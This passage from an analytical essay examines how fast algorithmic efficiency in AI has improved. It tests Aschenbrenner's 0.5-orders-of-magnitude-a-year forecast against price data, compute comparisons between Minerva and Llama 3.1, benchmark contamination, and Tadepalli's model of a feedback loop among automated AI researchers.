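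Denain also thinks that the 10,000x figure rests on too little data, since it comes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and that better training methods could change the slope.

The two positions are largely compatible. Someone who always wants the best model may pay more every year, even though last year's best gets much cheaper. In Denain's example, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years, if the fastest rate in his range holds. That is a short wait for most businesses, but it matters for Aschenbrenner's argument about automated AI researchers, because they would be expensive just when he expects them to start speeding up progress.

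Denain expects the decline to have limits. Very small models may never have strong general abilities, and models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest. He also says Epoch's 2025 price study "isn't ideal evidence" here because it leaves out reasoning models and is probably unusually vulnerable to developers tuning their models to the benchmarks. He promised a more rigorous analysis.

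## How much of the fall was algorithmic progress

Most of the 600-fold fall in cost that Aschenbrenner calculated probably came from using less computation, with cheaper chips and lower profit margins playing a small part. But much of the saving came from training small models for longer and from dropping Minerva's majority vote over 64 sampled answers, neither of which reduces the computation needed to train a better model. Judged on other evidence, his forecast of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year has still held up fairly well.

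### Price cuts without a better model

The price of reaching a given benchmark score can fall even when the model stays the same. In Epoch AI's data, the price of GPT-3 fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to $20 in September 2022. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, also get cheaper. The median price of Llama 2 13B across hosting companies fell from $0.35 in December 2023 to $0.22 the following April.

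When a seller cuts its price, it may have bought better chips, written more efficient software or accepted less profit, and buyers can't tell which. Epoch AI thought lower profit margins might explain some of the fall in prices but found no clear evidence that they did.

### Taking out margins and hardware

Gundlach and colleagues estimate the contribution of algorithms by removing other causes of the price fall. They first repeat their price regression on open-weight models alone, because competition between hosts should keep those prices close to the cost of running the chips. They then divide the result by the gain from hardware, which they take to be a 30% fall in cost each year, or a factor of 1.43, and credit the rest to algorithms. Their broad definition of algorithmic progress includes better training data and distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one.

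| Fall in cost per year | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All models | 5.3x | 11.7x |
| Open-weight models | 4.6x | 4.7x |
| Open-weight models, after removing hardware gains | 3.2x | 3.3x |
| 90% interval for the row above | 1.5x to 6.8x | 1.4x to 7.9x |

Restricting the data to open models barely changes the result on GPQA Diamond but changes it a lot on the mock AIME. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap to competition reducing profit margins on closed models. Developers of closed models may also have found better methods for mathematics, in which case part of the gap is algorithmic progress. Removing only hardware gains from the 11.7x leaves 8.2x.

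The hardware step may contain a small error. It divides by 1.43, but the study behind it is titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", which implies dividing by 1.3. The result for GPQA Diamond would then be 3.5x.

The choice of models matters much more. The figures in the table use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Including all open-weight models lowers the mock AIME estimate to 1.9x and the GPQA Diamond estimate to 0.85x, which means that costs on GPQA Diamond rose slightly once hardware gains were removed. Gundlach and colleagues justify the restriction by arguing that developers also optimise for other things, such as speed, and that buyers will usually pick the cheapest model that is good enough. This is reasonable for a study of prices, but selecting the best performers on a benchmark also favours models that were lucky on it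 or tuned to it, so 3x may be somewhat high.

Hosts of open models also may not sell near cost. Over four months, the price of Llama 2 13B fell at a rate of almost 4x a year, far faster than hardware improved, even though the model's parameters never changed. This is only one model, and new hosts may have moved the median price. Still, some of what looks like algorithmic progress in open-weight prices could be hosts cutting their margins.

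As a cross-check, Gundlach and colleagues cite *Intelligence per Watt*, a 2025 study by Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues that measured the energy efficiency of models run on local machines. It found a 3.1-fold gain from 2023 to 2025 with hardware held constant. That is only about 1.8x a year, so it matches Gundlach and colleagues' annual estimate less closely than the 3.1x figure suggests.

None of these rates is nearly high enough to account for the essay's figure. Over the 23 months between Minerva and Gemini 1.5 Flash, algorithmic gains of 3.2x a year would make a model about 9 times cheaper, and hardware gains would double that to about 18 times, whereas Aschenbrenner found a 600-fold drop. The price data used by Gundlach and colleagues start in April 2024, just before his comparison ends, so they don't show what happened earlier.

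### The same comparison in computation

Comparing model sizes instead of prices avoids the problem of margins and hardware. Google hasn't disclosed the size of Flash, but Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, scored 50% on MATH-500 in Epoch AI's data. Meta released it in July 2024, 25 months after Minerva.

Computation per token is roughly proportional to parameters, and Minerva needed 540 billion of them and 64 answers per problem. If the answers are equally long, Llama needs about 4,300 times less computation to write its single answer:

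(540 × 64) / (8 × 1) ≈ 4,300

This calculation leaves out the prompt. Processing a prompt token takes about as much computation as generating an answer token, but Minerva can process the prompt once for all 64 answers. With the 800-token prompt and 200-token answers from the earlier example, the ratio is about 920. It falls to about 550 if Llama generates 880 tokens per answer, as many as the essay implicitly allows for Flash.

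So the computation per problem fell by about as much as Aschenbrenner's price did, or more. Better hardware and lower margins aren't needed to explain the 600-fold drop in his price.

The comparison is very different for training computation, which is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. By the commonly quoted counts, Google trained PaLM, the base model for Minerva, on about 780 billion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion. The extra mathematical training that turned PaLM into Minerva added only 26 billion tokens.

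| | Minerva 540B | Llama 3.1 8B | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 540 billion | 8 billion | 68x |
| Answers per problem | 64 | 1 | 64x |
| Computation to write the answers | | | 4,300x |
| Training tokens | 0.8 trillion | 15 trillion | none (19x increase) |
| Training computation (operations) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^23 | 3.5x |

A 3.5-fold fall in training compute over 25 months is about 1.8x a year. This understates the gain in training efficiency, because Llama was also the better model (Minerva scored only 33.6% without voting) and Meta wasn't trying to reach 50% with as little training as possible. But inference cost fell 4,300-fold, so a fall in inference cost can be a poor guide to changes in training efficiency.

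Much of the gap comes from how the two companies divided their training computation between model size and data. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, a developer gets the best model for a given amount of training computation with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Minerva had about 1.5, so it was much too large for its data, while Llama 3.1 8B had about 1,900 and would be much too small if training were the only cost.

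With the computation Meta spent on Llama 3.1 8B, the rule would give a model of about 77 billion parameters. Reducing Minerva's 540 billion parameters to 77 billion, a factor of 7, mostly corrects its imbalance. Meta chose the further reduction to 8 billion, a factor of nearly 10, to make every answer cheaper. The split isn't exact, since the 77-billion-parameter model would have done better on MATH.

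Correcting the balance was a real discovery, but developers can make it only once. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli lists it among the easy gains that AI research has already used up.

Developers can repeatedly reduce inference compute by training smaller models for longer, but this takes more training compute. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting inference compute by a factor of ten takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. That can still save money for a company that answers billions of questions. A price study would then show a tenfold fall, even though no one had found a more efficient way to train models.

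Distillation shifts costs in a similar way. The small model may be cheap to train as well as to run, but only because someone already paid to train the large model it imitates. The saving is real if the large model was going to exist anyway, but it doesn't help a developer build the next large model, which is what Aschenbrenner's forecast is about.

### Whether 50% on MATH means the same thing each time

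All of this assumes that two models with the same MATH score are about equally able. Results in the Minerva paper give reason to doubt this. Minerva 8B scored 14.1% on MATH with a single answer, while PaLM 540B, which had not had the extra mathematical training, scored 8.8%. Going by MATH alone, a single research project had produced a better model that was 63 times smaller. But the gain didn't carry over to GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark made up of school word problems, where the small model scored 16.2% and the large one 56.5%.

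Developers can also train on the benchmark itself. OpenAI disclosed in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* that GPT-4's training data included problems from MATH's training set. This is legitimate because those problems are separate from the test problems, but it still prepares the model for the test. It probably helps some models more than others. When Lewkowycz and colleagues trained PaLM further on MATH problems, its score improved significantly, but Minerva, which had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, did not improve.

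Leaked test problems would be more serious. Lewkowycz and colleagues looked for signs of them using the 62-billion-parameter Minerva. They searched the mathematical web pages in its training data for text similar to 100 problems on which its answers agreed most strongly. None of the 250 closest passages contained any of the problems. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems that the model had solved, and found no clear sign that it did better on the originals. Discarding answers that resembled the official solutions also made little difference.

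Minerva's score therefore seems mostly free of contamination. The test problems are more likely to be in later models' training data, because MATH had been public for longer and some of its problems are on the web. Epoch AI warns that developers may train on benchmark data by accident or use what they know about a benchmark to guide training, and that this seems to have become more common since 2024. If so, the later score in the essay's comparison is somewhat inflated, and the true fall in cost was smaller than the essay claims.

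There is good evidence that the inflation wasn't large, at least for Flash. Epoch AI's table includes scores for Flash and GPT-4 on several other tests:

| Test | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Flash (May 2024) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, hardest level only | 23% | 23% |
| GPQA Diamond | 33% | 39% |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 1,186 | 1,227 |
| MMLU | 86% | 79% |

Flash matches GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions and beats it in Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers without an answer key. A model tuned only to MATH would be unlikely to do either. Flash is clearly behind GPT-4 only on MMLU, the knowledge test. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond also fell about 40x a year, so the fast decline wasn't limited to MATH.

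Flash tied with GPT-4 on the hardest MATH problems, so it probably did about as well as GPT-4 overall. That favours the higher of its two disputed scores on the full test, 54.9% rather than 40.9%. Epoch AI ran the evaluations on the hardest problems itself, so the tie doesn't depend on figures from Google or OpenAI.

Minerva was also a specialized model, and 95% of its extra training data came from mathematical web pages and scientific papers. Flash and Llama 3.1 8B are general-purpose models. If anything, targeted training gave the earlier model an advantage in this comparison.

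### How the forecast rate has fared

The 3x a year that remains after removing the effects of margins and hardware is about 0.5 OOMs, the rate Aschenbrenner extrapolated for training. This is encouraging for his forecast but doesn't test it, because the 3x describes inference. The interval for GPQA Diamond is also wide, giving 0.7 to 3.3 OOMs over four years, compared with his own range of 1 to 3.

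Tadepalli combines this estimate with three estimates from training. He gives half the weight to inference because his model of AI research depends on the cost of running AI researchers.

| Estimate | Gain per year | OOMs per year | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference cost, GPQA Diamond, open-weight models | 3.2x | 0.51 | 1/2 |
| Training computation, text | 2.7x | 0.43 | 1/6 |
| Training computation, images | 2.5x | 0.40 | 1/6 |
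| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1x | 0.04 | 1/6 |
| Weighted average | 2.5x | 0.40 | |

The lowest estimate comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which is based on retraining old model designs with and without particular improvements. The paper accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more as models get bigger. That leaves a gain of only 2.6x over the whole period for someone who never scales up. This is why the estimates differ by an order of magnitude. The leading developers do scale up, so the low figure is probably wrong for Aschenbrenner's purposes. Without it, the average estimate rises to about 3.0x a year.

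The training estimates all rely on data from 2023 or earlier, so they can't show whether the trend continued after Aschenbrenner's forecast. More recent evidence suggests that progress was at least as fast as he expected. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Anson Ho and new co-authors put many benchmarks on one scale and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about 6x a year, or 0.8 OOMs. Tadepalli reports that they attribute slightly more of the yearly growth in capability to software than to computation. If training computation grew 4.5x a year, the rate Tadepalli uses, that split implies a software gain of about 5x, close to their 6x estimate.

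Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has since said that much of the recent gain in capabilities came from better algorithms and not only from more computation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 operations by outside estimates, so these Claude models used less than five times as much. Under Aschenbrenner's trend for physical compute, the largest training runs would have used roughly 40 times as much as GPT-4 by mid-2026. The Claude models are still far more capable than GPT-4, which suggests that much of the improvement came from better methods. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so other companies may have needed more computation.

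These newer figures don't directly test the 0.5 OOMs either, because they include gains that Aschenbrenner would count as unhobbling. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in its capability index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. An estimate of 6x a year that includes those methods is compatible with 3x a year from pre-training.

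A better test would compare models on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI published its loss curve in November 2026, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). If the two companies also disclosed how much computation each model took, outside researchers could calculate the gain in pre-training efficiency directly. For now, 0.5 OOMs a year looks about right for pre-training, but too low for all the improvements that don't come from more computation.

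The exact rate matters more for Aschenbrenner's argument about automated AI researchers. Tadepalli models a similar feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research with no growth in computing power or human staff. In his model, progress keeps accelerating only if efficiency has been growing faster than the research effort behind it and AI takes over new research tasks quickly enough. He estimates from the growth of AI companies' staff that research effort has grown about 2.4x a year.

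Tadepalli's average of 2.5x barely passes the efficiency test. The 3.2x from inference prices passes comfortably, and the 1.8x implied by *Intelligence per Watt* fails. When he varied all his inputs at random, progress kept accelerating in 49% of cases. It did so in none of the cases in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. He doesn't treat the 49% as a probability, because the data are too noisy and come from a period when humans still did most of the research.
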